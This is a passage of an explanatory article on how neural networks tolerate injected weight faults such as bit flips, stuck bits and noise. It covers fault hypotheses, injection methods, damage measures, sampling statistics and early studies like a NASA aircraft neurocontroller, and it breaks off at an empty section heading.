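# Fault tolerance of neural networks under injected weight faults, and whether the fault assumptions are realistic

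## What are weight faults and fault hypotheses?

Research on the fault tolerance of neural networks examines how well a trained network keeps working when parts of it are damaged. Much of this research concerns the weights, the numbers a network acquires in training. Since around 1990, researchers have deliberately changed weights, measured how much the output degrades, and looked for networks whose output degrades less. Part of the early interest came from hopes for neuromorphic hardware, chips on which each neuron is a physical component, small and unreliable enough to disturb the weights. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) recount this history in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* and call robustness to weight faults an overlooked problem of AI safety. Whether they are right depends on how the faults in the experiments compare with the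 faults that lead to harm. The terms for that comparison come mostly from the older field of dependable computer engineering.

### A network as a table of weights

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with one further learned number, the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. Neurons stand in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. In the notation of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, layer $l$ computes

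$$y_l = \varphi(W_l\, y_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $y_{l-1}$ is the list of outputs from the layer before, $W_l$ the table of weights, $b_l$ the biases and $\varphi$ the nonlinear function. The last layer leaves out $\varphi$ and delivers raw scores, one per class if the network sorts images into classes.

Training adjusts a neural network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the values in memory, often millions of them, and the computation that uses them normally stay fixed. A weight fault occurs when a stored or used weight differs from its trained value (biases count as weights here).

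The effect of a weight fault is hard to predict from its size alone, because it also depends on the input. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.9 and a bias of 0.2 outputs 0 on the inputs 0.8 and 1.0, because the sum is −0.3. If a fault changes the first weight to −0.5, the sum drops to −1.1 and the output is still 0. But if the second input is 0 instead of 1.0, the healthy neuron outputs 0.6 and the faulty one outputs 0.

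### What one flipped bit does

Each weight is stored in memory as a string of bits. A bit flip inverts one of these bits, and its effect can be very large or almost negligible. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent $E$, and 23 give a fraction $F$. The value is $\pm 2^{E-127} \times (1 + F/2^{23})$. For example, the weight 0.5 has $E = 126$ (01111110 in binary) and $F = 0$.

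| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Of the 32 possible bit flips, one makes the weight enormous and the other 31 change it by at most 1. The harmful flip is in the top exponent bit, which is 0 for every weight between −2 and 2 and becomes 1 when flipped. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) gives two more examples, in which this flip turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷ and 1.0 into infinity.

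An 8-bit integer weight has no such bit. In the usual two's-complement encoding, the bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, with −128 for the top one, so a single flip can move the weight by at most 128 steps. The size of a step depends on the scale. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh use an 8-bit format that runs from −2 to 1.984375, so a step is 1/64 and the largest change from one flip is 2, for example from 0.5 to −1.5. But the smallest change is about 0.016, some 260,000 times the smallest change in the floating-point version.

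Their experiments flip many bits at random. Each bit has the same chance of flipping, the bit error rate, and the damaged weight is

$$\hat W = f(b(W) \oplus M)$$

Here $b$ turns the weight into bits, $M$ has a 1 at every position that flips, $\oplus$ (exclusive or) inverts those positions, and $f$ turns the bits back into a number. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh hold that floating-point networks cannot operate under faults unless the top exponent bit is safe, and they assume in all their floating-point tests that it never flips. Without this assumption, a network of ten million 32-bit weights would have on average about a hundred weights with that bit flipped at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, the lowest they try.

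The assumption that the worst bit never flips is plausible, since error-correcting memory could protect the bit, or designers could clamp all weights to the range between −2 and 2, where it is always 0. But the assumption strongly affects how the formats compare. With the bit excluded, the floating-point networks tolerated faults better, and Fuengfusin and Tamukoh compared models in the 8-bit format at a tenth of the bit error rate because those models had failed more often. If the bit could flip, the ranking would probably reverse.

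### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant while it produces no error. Many errors never cause a failure. The system may contain redundancy, some of it unplanned, or the wrong value may disappear before anything uses it, as it does in the neuron above when the sum is negative either way.

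For example, a particle strikes a memory cell (fault), the stored weight becomes wrong (error), and a camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign (failure). The wrong weight is an error within the memory, but it can also be a fault for the network because, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, the failure of a component is a fault for the larger system that contains it. The memory fails when it delivers the wrong weight, and that failure is a fault for the network. Research on weight faults uses the term in this second sense. It starts from the wrong weight and usually leaves open what happened in the hardware to produce it.

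A transient fault corrupts a value once and leaves the hardware intact, while a permanent fault lasts until someone repairs or replaces the part. The distinction is slightly less clear for stored weights. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, a set of slides on a computer design for cars, aircraft and trains, notes that a transient fault can leave a "quasi-permanent" error in the stored state. For example, a flipped weight stays wrong until something rewrites it.

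A network can fail without warning, returning a wrong classification on time and in the proper format. If hardware caused the error and no crash, alarm or check reveals it, engineers call it silent data corruption.

### Random and systematic faults

A random hardware fault arises unpredictably in operation, and engineers can assign it an hourly rate. A systematic fault is one that people build in through a wrong specification, a design mistake, bad training data or a coding error. It appears "whenever particular conditions of use are encountered", according to *systematic fault* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to the companion entry, *systematic failure* (2014), only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can eliminate the resulting failure. Replacing the part with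 an identical new one does not help.

The boundary between random hardware failures and systematic failures is less clear than the definitions suggest. The IEC attributes random hardware failures to "degradation mechanisms", and Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, objected that a few stray photons can flip a memory bit at random without anything one would normally call degradation. The objection to the wording seems right, but such a flip still has a rate and no fixed trigger, which is what matters for the distinction. Kopetz notes that some software design errors, such as mistakes in synchronising processes, produce failures that look from outside exactly like transient hardware failures. Because failures are classified by cause, their symptoms may not reveal which class they belong to.

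If three copies of a network run on separate chips that fail independently, a majority vote will correct for a random bit flip in one copy. Voting doesn't help if the network learned to miss cyclists at dusk, because all three copies will miss the same cyclist. Avižienis and colleagues say that, in computers generally, identical channels can handle physical faults, but reproducible design faults require channels that different people have designed differently.

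According to an IEC overview (2022), safety engineers in the 1970s designed mainly against random hardware failures, but complex systems later required much more attention to systematic failures. The overview cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. In that study, the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of cases and arose before entry into service in more than 60%. The sample is small and covers chemical plants and machinery, not neural networks, but it gives some reason not to assume that random faults pose most of the danger.

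### From fault model to fault hypothesis

A fault model describes one kind of fault, such as "one random bit of one weight flips". Researchers have used so many that *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of 220 articles, sorts those articles partly by fault and error model. A fault hypothesis is the full set of assumptions about which faults can occur, where, how many at once and how often. It can include a single fault model, but that model does not define, for example, how many faults a system must survive in a day.

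Kopetz considers the fault hypothesis the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. It divides all conceivable faults into covered and uncovered ones. He requires it to specify which unit fails as a whole, how that unit can fail, how often each kind of failure occurs, how the system detects the failure, and how long it takes to recover damaged state. The unit can be much larger than one bit of one weight. In a safety-critical application, he treats an entire chip as a single unit that can fail in an arbitrary manner, because everything on it shares a power supply, a timing source and a piece of silicon.

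The fault hypothesis matters because nobody can verify the required reliability by testing alone. Kopetz considers systems that may fail about once in 10⁹ hours, or over 100,000 years, built from components that fail a thousand times as often. The safety argument must therefore combine experimental evidence about the components with a model of the whole system, and that model is valid only if its assumptions are true. He calls the extent to which reality meets these assumptions the assumption coverage. Suppose a component suffers 1,000 faults per 10⁹ hours, and the system tolerates every fault the hypothesis covers, but 1% of faults fall outside it. If each of those 10 uncovered faults brings the system down, the system fails ten times as often as its target allows.

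According to Avižienis and colleagues, a fault hypothesis can be wrong because a component fails in a way the designers did not assume, or because several components fail together from a common cause when the designers assumed they would fail independently. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, a study of networks that store and recall patterns, found as early as 1989 that neural structures are not fault tolerant by definition and that their degree of tolerance depends heavily on the assumed physical fault model.

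### What counts as tolerance

Write $f_W(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $W$ on the input $x$, and $U$ for the damage, so that the faulty network computes $f_{W+U}(x)$. Let $H$ be the set of all damage that the fault hypothesis allows. The network is ε-fault tolerant if

$$\| f_{W+U}(x) - f_W(x) \| \le \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ under consideration and every $U$ in $H$. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (2019) uses essentially this inequality, with inputs from the training set. Setting ε = 0 demands complete tolerance, and a positive ε leaves room for graceful degradation.

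For a classifier, often only the decision matters, meaning the class with the highest score. If no score moves by more than ε, the highest score falls by at most ε and every other score rises by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε guarantees the same decision. For example, a network that scores "car" at 4.1 and the next-highest class, "truck", at 2.9 will still choose "car" under any damage that moves each score by less than 0.6. The decision can also stay the same when scores move by more than ε, as when damage adds 10 to every score.

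"Every $U$ in $H$" is a severe demand. If $H$ permits a flip of any single bit in a 32-bit weight, ε may have to be astronomically large on account of one bit in 32. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard random failures as the most realistic case for hardware and worst-case bounds as too pessimistic for it, so they ask for a probability instead. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if

$$P(\text{added loss} \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta$$

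where the loss is a number that measures how badly the output misses the true answer. This is a sensible way to treat bit flips, but the probability runs over the inputs as well as the faults. With δ at 1%, a network can meet the definition and still go badly wrong on one input in a hundred under every fault that $H$ allows. If the faults are permanent, it can also meet the definition while one device in a hundred is useless from the first day.

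Papers also differ in what they measure error against. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) uses the function that the network is supposed to approximate, not the fault-free output. The fault-free network already misses that function by up to ε′, so if the total error allowed is ε, faults can add at most ε − ε′. Measuring against the fault-free output ignores whether that output was correct, so a network that makes the same errors before and after a fault counts as perfectly tolerant.

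All these definitions yield results of the form "if the damage lies in $H$, the output stays acceptable". Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. How much such a result contributes to safety depends on whether the hypothesis is true of the hardware on which the network will run, and whether it covers the things that can cause harm. For example, a network that learned from mislabelled images holds exactly the weights that training gave it, so it has no weight fault to tolerate and $U$ is zero, but it will still get the same images wrong every time.

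## Which weight faults are injected, and how is the damage measured?

To implement a fault hypothesis in code, researchers must decide which weights change, by how much, how many at once and for how long. They must also decide what counts as damage. Researchers make these choices differently, so the same network can look robust or fragile.

### Seven ways to damage a weight

In the table, $w$ is the trained weight and $\hat w$ the faulty one. The random number $z$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. As before, $b$ turns a weight into bits and $f$ turns bits into a weight. The pattern $e_j$ has a single 1, at position $j$, and $M$ has a 1 wherever a bit flips.

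| Fault model | Faulty weight $\hat w$ | Hardware damage it represents | How many weights, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost weight | $0$ | Broken connection | One or a random selection; permanent |
| Weight stuck at an extreme | $+w_{\max}$ or $-w_{\max}$ | Saturated analogue circuit | One or a random selection; permanent |
| Additive noise | $w + \sigma z$ | Imprecise analogue storage | All, independently; fixed, or redrawn at each use |
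| Multiplicative noise | $w(1 + \sigma z)$ | Analogue imprecision that grows with the weight | All, independently; fixed, or redrawn at each use |
| Single bit flip | $f(b(w) \oplus e_j)$ | Particle strike on a memory cell | One bit of one weight; until something rewrites it |
| Flips at bit error rate $p$ | $f(b(w) \oplus M)$ | Memory running at too low a voltage | Every bit, independently, with probability $p$; while the voltage stays low |
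| Stuck-at bit | $f(b(w))$ with bit $j$ held at 0 or 1 | Defective memory cell | One bit of one weight; permanent |

Most studies inject these faults after training. In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) distinguish these operational faults from faults during learning, and mainly study the latter. The two cases can differ a lot, because a network trained on damaged hardware can adapt to the damage.

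Kulakov and colleagues compare a lost weight to an open circuit or a dead synapse and regard it as a severe fault. That fits a chip with one physical connection per weight. The fault is fairly mild in a 32-bit memory, where losing a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.5, while the worst bit flip changes it by about 10³⁸. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) mentions a design that deliberately produces this fault by detecting faulty memory reads and replacing them with zero. A weight stuck at an extreme value can do more harm than a lost one, but $w_{\max}$ still limits the damage.

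Gaussian noise changes every weight, usually by a small amount. With $\sigma = 0.1$, additive noise typically changes a weight of 0.01 by ten times its size, while multiplicative noise changes it by a tenth of its size. Both changes are far smaller than the one caused by flipping the top exponent bit, so tolerance of noise is poor evidence of tolerance of bit flips in floating-point weights.

Many studies of digital hardware inject a single bit flip. In *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys use it to represent one energetic particle, such as a cosmic ray, hitting the memory. Under this model, every bit is equally likely to flip and there are no other faults. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TreeFI* that real faults can corrupt several bits or cluster in space and time, but they do not study whether the single-flip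 model is realistic.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flip single bits in the weights of language models. Error-correcting memory would normally repair this fault, as they concede for memory outside the processor chip. They argue that some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection, and that one flip is the smallest disturbance worth studying. The second point is a good reason to run the experiment but is not evidence that such faults reach the weights.

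Stutz and colleagues flip bits at a fixed error rate $p$ to simulate memory that runs below its safe voltage to save energy. Manufacturing variation makes some cells weaker than others, and a cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at lower ones too. Raising $p$ therefore keeps the existing flips and adds new ones.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) splits $p$ into the probability that a cell is faulty and the probability that a faulty cell returns a wrong bit when read. It sets the second probability to 100%, so the same bits are wrong at every read. Under this assumption, each random pattern represents one chip, so averaging over patterns gives an average over chips.

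The number of faults differs greatly between these fault models. A network of 25 million 32-bit weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet50, has 800 million bits. A single-flip experiment corrupts one of them, while a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ flips 8,000 on average. Memory that corrects one flip per 64-bit word would repair nearly all of these, leaving two or three words with two flips each. Such protection can therefore matter more than whether the error rate is, for example, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴.

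A stuck-at fault has no effect if the stored bit already has the stuck value. Each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, and one of these always matches the stored value, so exactly half of all possible stuck-at faults leave a fixed set of weights unchanged. The other half have the same immediate effect as single bit flips. Reloading the weights removes a flip but not a stuck bit. Most software experiments never reload the weights, so the distinction between permanent faults (stuck bits) and transient faults (flips) makes little difference in them.

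### Running an injection campaign

A group of researchers from Turin and Lyon has studied stuck-at bits in weights since 2019. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the group's procedure:

1. Run the fault-free network on a set of test inputs and store its outputs. This is the "golden" run.
2. Draw up a list of fault locations, each with a layer, a connection, a bit and the value at which the bit is stuck.
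3. Corrupt the weight at the first location.
4. Run the faulty network on the same inputs.
5. Compare its outputs with the golden ones, input by input.
6. Restore the weight and move on to the next location.

They call a fault masked if it makes no difference, safe if the top class stays the same and its confidence score changes by less than 5%, and unsafe otherwise. They tested a small classifier of handwritten digits on 37 images and Tiny YOLO, an object detector, on seven. Each digit took about 47 milliseconds, so running all 37 images for each of the roughly 37,700 faults injected into the classifier would take about 18 hours.

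Injecting faults into a simulation of the chip's circuits takes far longer than injecting them in software. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) cites 25 minutes for a single inference by a seven-layer network. At that speed, 16,600 injections with one image each would take more than nine months. The survey rates software injection as cheap and easy to control but not very realistic, and rates tests that expose the actual chip to radiation as the most realistic.

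The golden run works as a reference only if a fault-free network always produces the same output. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so Huang and colleagues make the model output the highest-scoring token (a word or part of one) every time. Their tool, LLMFI, can set the flip to happen while the model processes the prompt, while it produces the first token of the answer, or later. The flipped weight then stays wrong until the answer is complete.

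An experiment on a small network can test every possible fault in each parameter. Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to perform one step of the AES cipher, which turns one byte into another. They gave each parameter in turn every faulty value it could take and tried the possible inputs. They found 6,978 wrong outputs in 264,011,776 cases, or about 0.0026%. Faults in the weights between the hidden and output layers caused 6,810 of these. Few experiments are this thorough, but the result holds only for one wrong parameter at a time. They also used coarse integer weights, with about 30 faulty values per parameter, so no fault could be very large.

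Exhaustive injection quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of attacks on networks in shared computers, covers every bit of eight networks that classify digits, the largest with 85,670 parameters. The same analysis of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken an estimated 942 days. For VGG16 and other large networks, the experimenters therefore flipped only the top exponent bit, in samples of 20,000 parameters, and tested on a tenth of the images. These shortcuts will miss any harm done by other bits.

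### What the damage measures hide

The most common measure is loss of accuracy, the accuracy of the fault-free network minus that of the faulty one. *Terminal Brain Damage* divides this loss by the original accuracy and counts a fault as damaging if the relative drop exceeds 10%. Stutz and colleagues report the error rate after injection, averaged over random fault patterns. These measures all average over the test inputs, so accidental corrections offset new mistakes. Suppose a fault changes 200 of 10,000 predictions from right to wrong, 80 from wrong to right and 20 from one wrong class to another. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 3% of the predictions have changed.

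Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. If a network is equally accurate on ten equally common classes and a fault makes it miss one class completely, the relative drop is exactly 10%, which falls just short of the threshold in *Terminal Brain Damage*, although that study also measures accuracy by class. The 2022 survey asks whether a classifier that drops from 90% to 88% is still acceptable. The two percentages are not enough to answer this, because it depends on which additional inputs the classifier now gets wrong.

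The test can also hide damage. Huang and colleagues found that the first token determines the answer to a multiple-choice question, so bit flips at later tokens hardly affected accuracy, whatever they did to the rest of the text. Faults also had little measurable effect in languages where the models' accuracy was already near chance, but this is weak evidence of tolerance because accuracy had little room to fall.

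The share of changed top predictions avoids the cancelling because it compares the faulty network with the fault-free one on each input. In the example, it is 3%. But this measure counts corrections as damage and does not reflect how serious each change is. It also misses a fault that cuts the network's confidence from 99% to 51% without changing the top class, which is why Ruospo and Pappalardo's group includes the confidence score in its definition of an unsafe fault.

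A third measure, the share of critical faults, is the percentage of injected faults whose damage exceeds some limit, and it can depend heavily on that limit. Traiola and colleagues tested ResNet-18, an image classifier, in several number formats. With the limit set at a 0.5% loss in accuracy, 8.44% of bit flips were critical in the 32-bit floating-point version and 4.22% in the 8-bit version. With the limit at 10%, the shares were 8.19% and 0.38%. The 8-bit version therefore looks twice as robust under the first limit and more than twenty times as robust under the second. Many 8-bit flips do moderate damage, while floating-point flips tend to be either harmless or ruinous.

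Even for the same network, the share of damaging faults also depends on what the experimenters count. In the smallest standard digit classifier in *Terminal Brain Damage*, 50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%. But only about 1.6% of all possible single-bit flips did that much damage, because most of a parameter's bits are harmless to flip. Among stuck-at faults the share would be about 0.8%, since half of them hold a bit at the value it already has. To convert any of these shares into failures per hour, engineers would need the hourly rate of the corresponding faults, which software injection cannot measure.

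### Sampling from 800 million faults

Most campaigns inject a random sample of the possible faults and estimate the critical share from it. The usual formula for the sample size is

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ the margin of error, $t$ a constant that depends on the confidence level, and $p$ the expected share of critical faults (not the bit error rate). If researchers have no idea what $p$ is, they set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

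For single bit flips in 25 million 32-bit weights, $N$ is 800 million. With a margin of one percentage point ($e = 0.01$) and 99% confidence ($t \approx 2.58$), the second term in the denominator is about 80,000/1.664, or 48,000, so $n$ is about 16,600. For a network ten times as large, $n$ would be practically the same.

This sample is large enough to assess the network as a whole but can be much too small to assess its parts. Each of the 32 bit positions gets about 520 injections, but a layer with 432 weights gets 0.3 on average, so three times out of four the sample misses that layer completely. The margin of error also covers only the sampling of faults, not of test inputs. Ruospo and Pappalardo's group chose nearly 10,000 faults per layer for a margin of one point, but tested Tiny YOLO on only seven images. One image, of several horses, produced noticeably more unsafe faults than the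 others, so different images could have changed the result by far more than the stated margin.

Two papers at the 2023 Design, Automation and Test in Europe (DATE) conference addressed the sampling problem. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the same probability of failure in every trial. That probability clearly varies across layers and bit positions, so they recommend a separate sample for each group of faults that researchers want to judge. They checked four sampling schemes against exhaustive injection of stuck-at faults in two image classifiers, which took about 37 days for ResNet-20 (17,174,144 faults) and 54 days for MobileNetV2 (141,029,376 faults).

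| Sampling scheme | ResNet-20: injections | ResNet-20: average error margin per layer | MobileNetV2: injections | MobileNetV2: average error margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled sample | 16,625 | 1.57% | 16,639 | 3.28% |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19% | 838,988 | 0.01% |
| One sample per bit position in each layer, $p = 0.5$ | 4,885,760 | 0.06% | 14,894,400 | 0.001% |
| The same, with $p$ estimated from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08% | 778,951 | 0.008% |

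The pooled sample put only 27 injections into the first layer of ResNet-20, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points at $p = 0.5$. The last scheme in the table needs fewer injections because it sets $p$ for each bit position according to how far a flip there moves the weights on average, from near 0 where the change is small up to 0.5 where it is large. The bit position with the smallest change gets $p = 0$, for which the formula requires no injections. The guess that small changes do little harm held up for these two networks, but researchers will mostly want to use the scheme on networks that are too large to check exhaustively.

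In the other DATE paper, Traiola and colleagues sampled each layer separately, injecting about 292,000 faults into LeNet-5, a digit classifier, and 2,100,000 into ResNet-18. They then trained a random forest to predict which of the remaining bits are critical, using features such as the layer, the bit position and the sign of the weight. A designer could then protect only the critical bits.

The random forest's high overall accuracy is misleading because almost all bits are harmless. For the 8-bit LeNet-5, with a tolerated loss of 0.5%, it classified over 99% of bits correctly but missed about two thirds of the critical ones. A version that gives more weight to the rare critical bits is clearly better for protecting a network, because it missed practically none of them, although it raised false alarms on about 6% of bits.

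Bires and colleagues also group faults by the value of the weight, since the same bit flip can change one weight a little and another enormously. They inject more faults into groups that are common and hard to predict, then count each group's results in proportion to its size. For the small classifier ResNet8, this took 79,426 injections into weights and an hour and a half, compared with 753,050 injections and over 14 hours for an earlier method. They compared their method with exhaustive injection only for activations, the values neurons output. For weights, they showed that its estimates differ by less than 0.05 percentage points from those of other sampling methods. This agreement supports the estimates but would not reveal an error common to all the methods.

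Sampling by layer, bit position or value still does not help much if the few critical bits have nothing obvious in common. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports injecting 500 random fault patterns, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, into OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) made it collapse. In representative cases, a single faulty bit was enough to reproduce the collapse.

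If a single bit caused each of the 26 collapses, the 5.2% collapse rate implies about 180 such bits among some 680 million. A pooled sample of 16,600 single flips would then have about a 0.4% chance of including even one of them. A random pattern with many flips is more likely to include one, but researchers who tested only ten patterns would still see no collapse 59% of the time.

### The Turin and Lyon groups' conclusions

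In 2025, Ruospo and Pappalardo's group reviewed its own work and the wider literature on permanent faults in weights, and drew three conclusions. Networks are not inherently robust, the exponent bits are the critical ones in 32-bit floating-point weights, and results do not generalise. Each network needs its own analysis, and even updating its weights could change the outcome. This makes it difficult to certify a network that receives regular updates, because in principle each update calls for a new fault-injection campaign.

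The group also acknowledges that a software fault in a weight only roughly represents the hardware, and that single flips matter only where memory lacks error correction. As components shrink, several faults at once become more likely, but most studies still inject one at a time. Kulakov and colleagues warn that results for single faults cannot simply be added up, since a network may tolerate each fault separately and still fail abruptly once enough accumulate.

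Some researchers therefore inject many flips at once. Ruospo and Pappalardo's group objects that the possible combinations are practically infinite and that nobody has a statistical basis for choosing among them. This is a fair criticism of patterns picked by hand, but it seems too strong for independent flips at a fixed bit error rate. That model assigns a probability to every pattern, so researchers can draw patterns at random and calculate a margin of error in the usual way.

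## Are neural networks naturally tolerant of weight faults?

Engineers who planned neural hardware in the 1980s often assumed that the networks would naturally tolerate faults. May and Hammerstrom (1988), in *Fault Simulation of a Wafer-Scale Integrated Neural Network*, started from the premise that neural networks degrade gracefully. They were working on a design that relied heavily on this premise because it would fill an entire silicon wafer, where some manufacturing defects are practically certain.

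The idea that neural networks naturally tolerate weight faults came from the brain, which keeps working while individual neurons die. An artificial network also spreads its work over many connections, so losing a few should make the output only slightly worse. This argument holds only if the connections share the work fairly evenly. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 contributions of 0.01 each. Losing one lowers the sum from 1 to 0.99. If instead one connection contributes 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1, the sum is still 1, but losing the large contribution lowers it to 0.1. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs, and both arrangements produce the same output, so training doesn't particularly favor the safer one.

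Experiments soon gave mixed results. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, damaged the weights of CMAC, a network that adds up a small set of stored weights for each input. When the network generalised more, lost weights did less harm, but weights stuck at an extreme value did more. This is plausibly because such a network needs smaller weights and shares each one among more inputs. Losing a small weight changes the output only slightly, but a small weight that jumps to the maximum changes it a lot, and for more inputs.

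Another study from 1989, *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories*, found that tolerance also depended on the information the network stored. Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, saw some graceful degradation in a pattern-recognition task, but a single-layer network was considerably less tolerant than any multilayer one. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, a study of character recognition, concluded that tolerance is not self-evident and requires a suitable learning scheme. By 1992, the claim that neural networks are naturally tolerant was controversial enough for Bolt to examine it in a doctoral thesis at York, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks: are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?*

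### Five critical weights in an aircraft controller

*Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Neurocontrol Architectures* (Troudet and Merrill, NASA, 1992) describes one of the most detailed early tests, on a network that flies a simulated fighter aircraft. The network has 13 inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and two outputs. It reads the aircraft's speed, pitch rate and other measurements, and sets the fuel flow and the angle of the engine nozzle. The intended hardware was an analogue chip with a separate circuit for each weight, so losing a single weight was a realistic fault.

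Troudet and Merrill set each of the 250 weights between neurons to zero, one at a time, and simulated the aircraft's response to the pilot's commands. Zeroing any one of 235 weights had little effect. Zeroing any one of another ten noticeably degraded control, for example by leaving a permanent gap between commanded and actual speed. Zeroing any one of the remaining five made the aircraft unstable, with growing oscillations in speed and pitch. They concluded that the network distributes its processing only partially.

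The same controller also degraded gracefully when Troudet and Merrill removed up to four non-critical weights at once from the neuron that controls fuel flow. Performance stayed acceptable in all the random combinations they tried, but removing some combinations of five non-critical weights caused large deviations. An experimenter would therefore have judged the network tolerant or fragile depending on whether they tested only non-critical weights or started with the five critical ones.

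A weight's size did not reliably indicate its importance. The two critical weights leading to the nozzle neuron were the largest in their group, and one was five times as large as the group's largest non-critical weight. But the weights leading to the fuel-flow neuron were much larger, and the controller could lose any one of them and still follow commands satisfactorily.

Weights stuck at +1 or −1, the ends of the chip's range, did much more harm than lost weights. The controller was also sensitive to small errors in all weights at once. It became unstable when the chip stored weights in four bits or fewer, performed acceptably with seven, and nearly normally with eight.

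Retraining usually compensated for a stuck weight. Troudet and Merrill tested the 15 most important weights, each stuck at −1, 0 and +1. The retrained controller performed excellently in 44 of the 45 cases and kept a steady tracking error in the other. This shows that the network had enough spare capacity to do its task without the damaged weight, but not that it could tolerate the fault when it occurred. Something still has to fly the aircraft while the network relearns, and Troudet and Merrill left open whether that would require a second controller. They also cautioned that control could deteriorate too severely for the aircraft's response to give early warning of the fault.

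### How many copies mask every single fault?

If a network depends too heavily on a few connections, an obvious remedy is to duplicate them. Troudet and Merrill considered replacing a critical weight with several parallel ones, each a fraction of the original. Two half-weights are enough for the critical weight in the first layer, because the aircraft remains stable with half the original value. The critical weights in the output layer must each be split into three, because the aircraft needs about two thirds of the original value to remain stable.

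Replacing a weight $w$ with $k$ parallel weights of size $w/k$ protects against lost weights but not against weights stuck at an extreme. Losing one of the parallel weights changes the total by only $w/k$. But if one sticks at the extreme of opposite sign, the total changes by $w_{\max} + |w|/k$, which is more than $w_{\max}$ for any $k$. Troudet and Merrill therefore expected only a limited gain from the method.

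Designers can avoid this by keeping all copies at full strength, so that the sum grows with the number of copies while the damage from one fault stays the same. Take an output neuron that answers yes if its sum is positive and no if it is negative. On its most difficult input, let the healthy sum have size $m\,w_{\max}$. With $k$ full-strength copies of every hidden neuron, and the output bias multiplied by $k$, the sum becomes $k\,m\,w_{\max}$. If the hidden neurons' outputs lie between −1 and 1, a single stuck weight in the output layer can shift the sum by at most $2w_{\max}$, so the answer is safe if

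$$k\,m > 2$$

In the simplest network, one hidden neuron decides the answer through a weight of $w_{\max}$, so $m = 1$. Three copies are necessary because with two, the healthy copy and the faulty one cancel out. Real decisions are often closer, and if $m = 0.1$, the guarantee requires 21 copies.

Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, analysed replication of this kind. They showed that anything less than triplication leaves some single faults unmasked, and that the number of copies needed depends on the network's task and is usually much higher. For most networks, they considered it better to run three copies of the whole network and take a majority vote. Yet their networks tolerated many single faults without any copies, and the first extra copy brought the largest improvement.

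They also compared testing every connection with testing a small random fraction. The two methods gave very similar estimates of partial tolerance, and for a fixed fraction the random estimate became more accurate as the networks grew. Random testing is therefore useful for estimating what share of faults is harmful, but less useful for finding the harmful connections. In the aircraft controller, a random test of 25 of the 250 weights would miss all five critical ones nearly six times out of ten.

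### Faulty weights and faulty neurons

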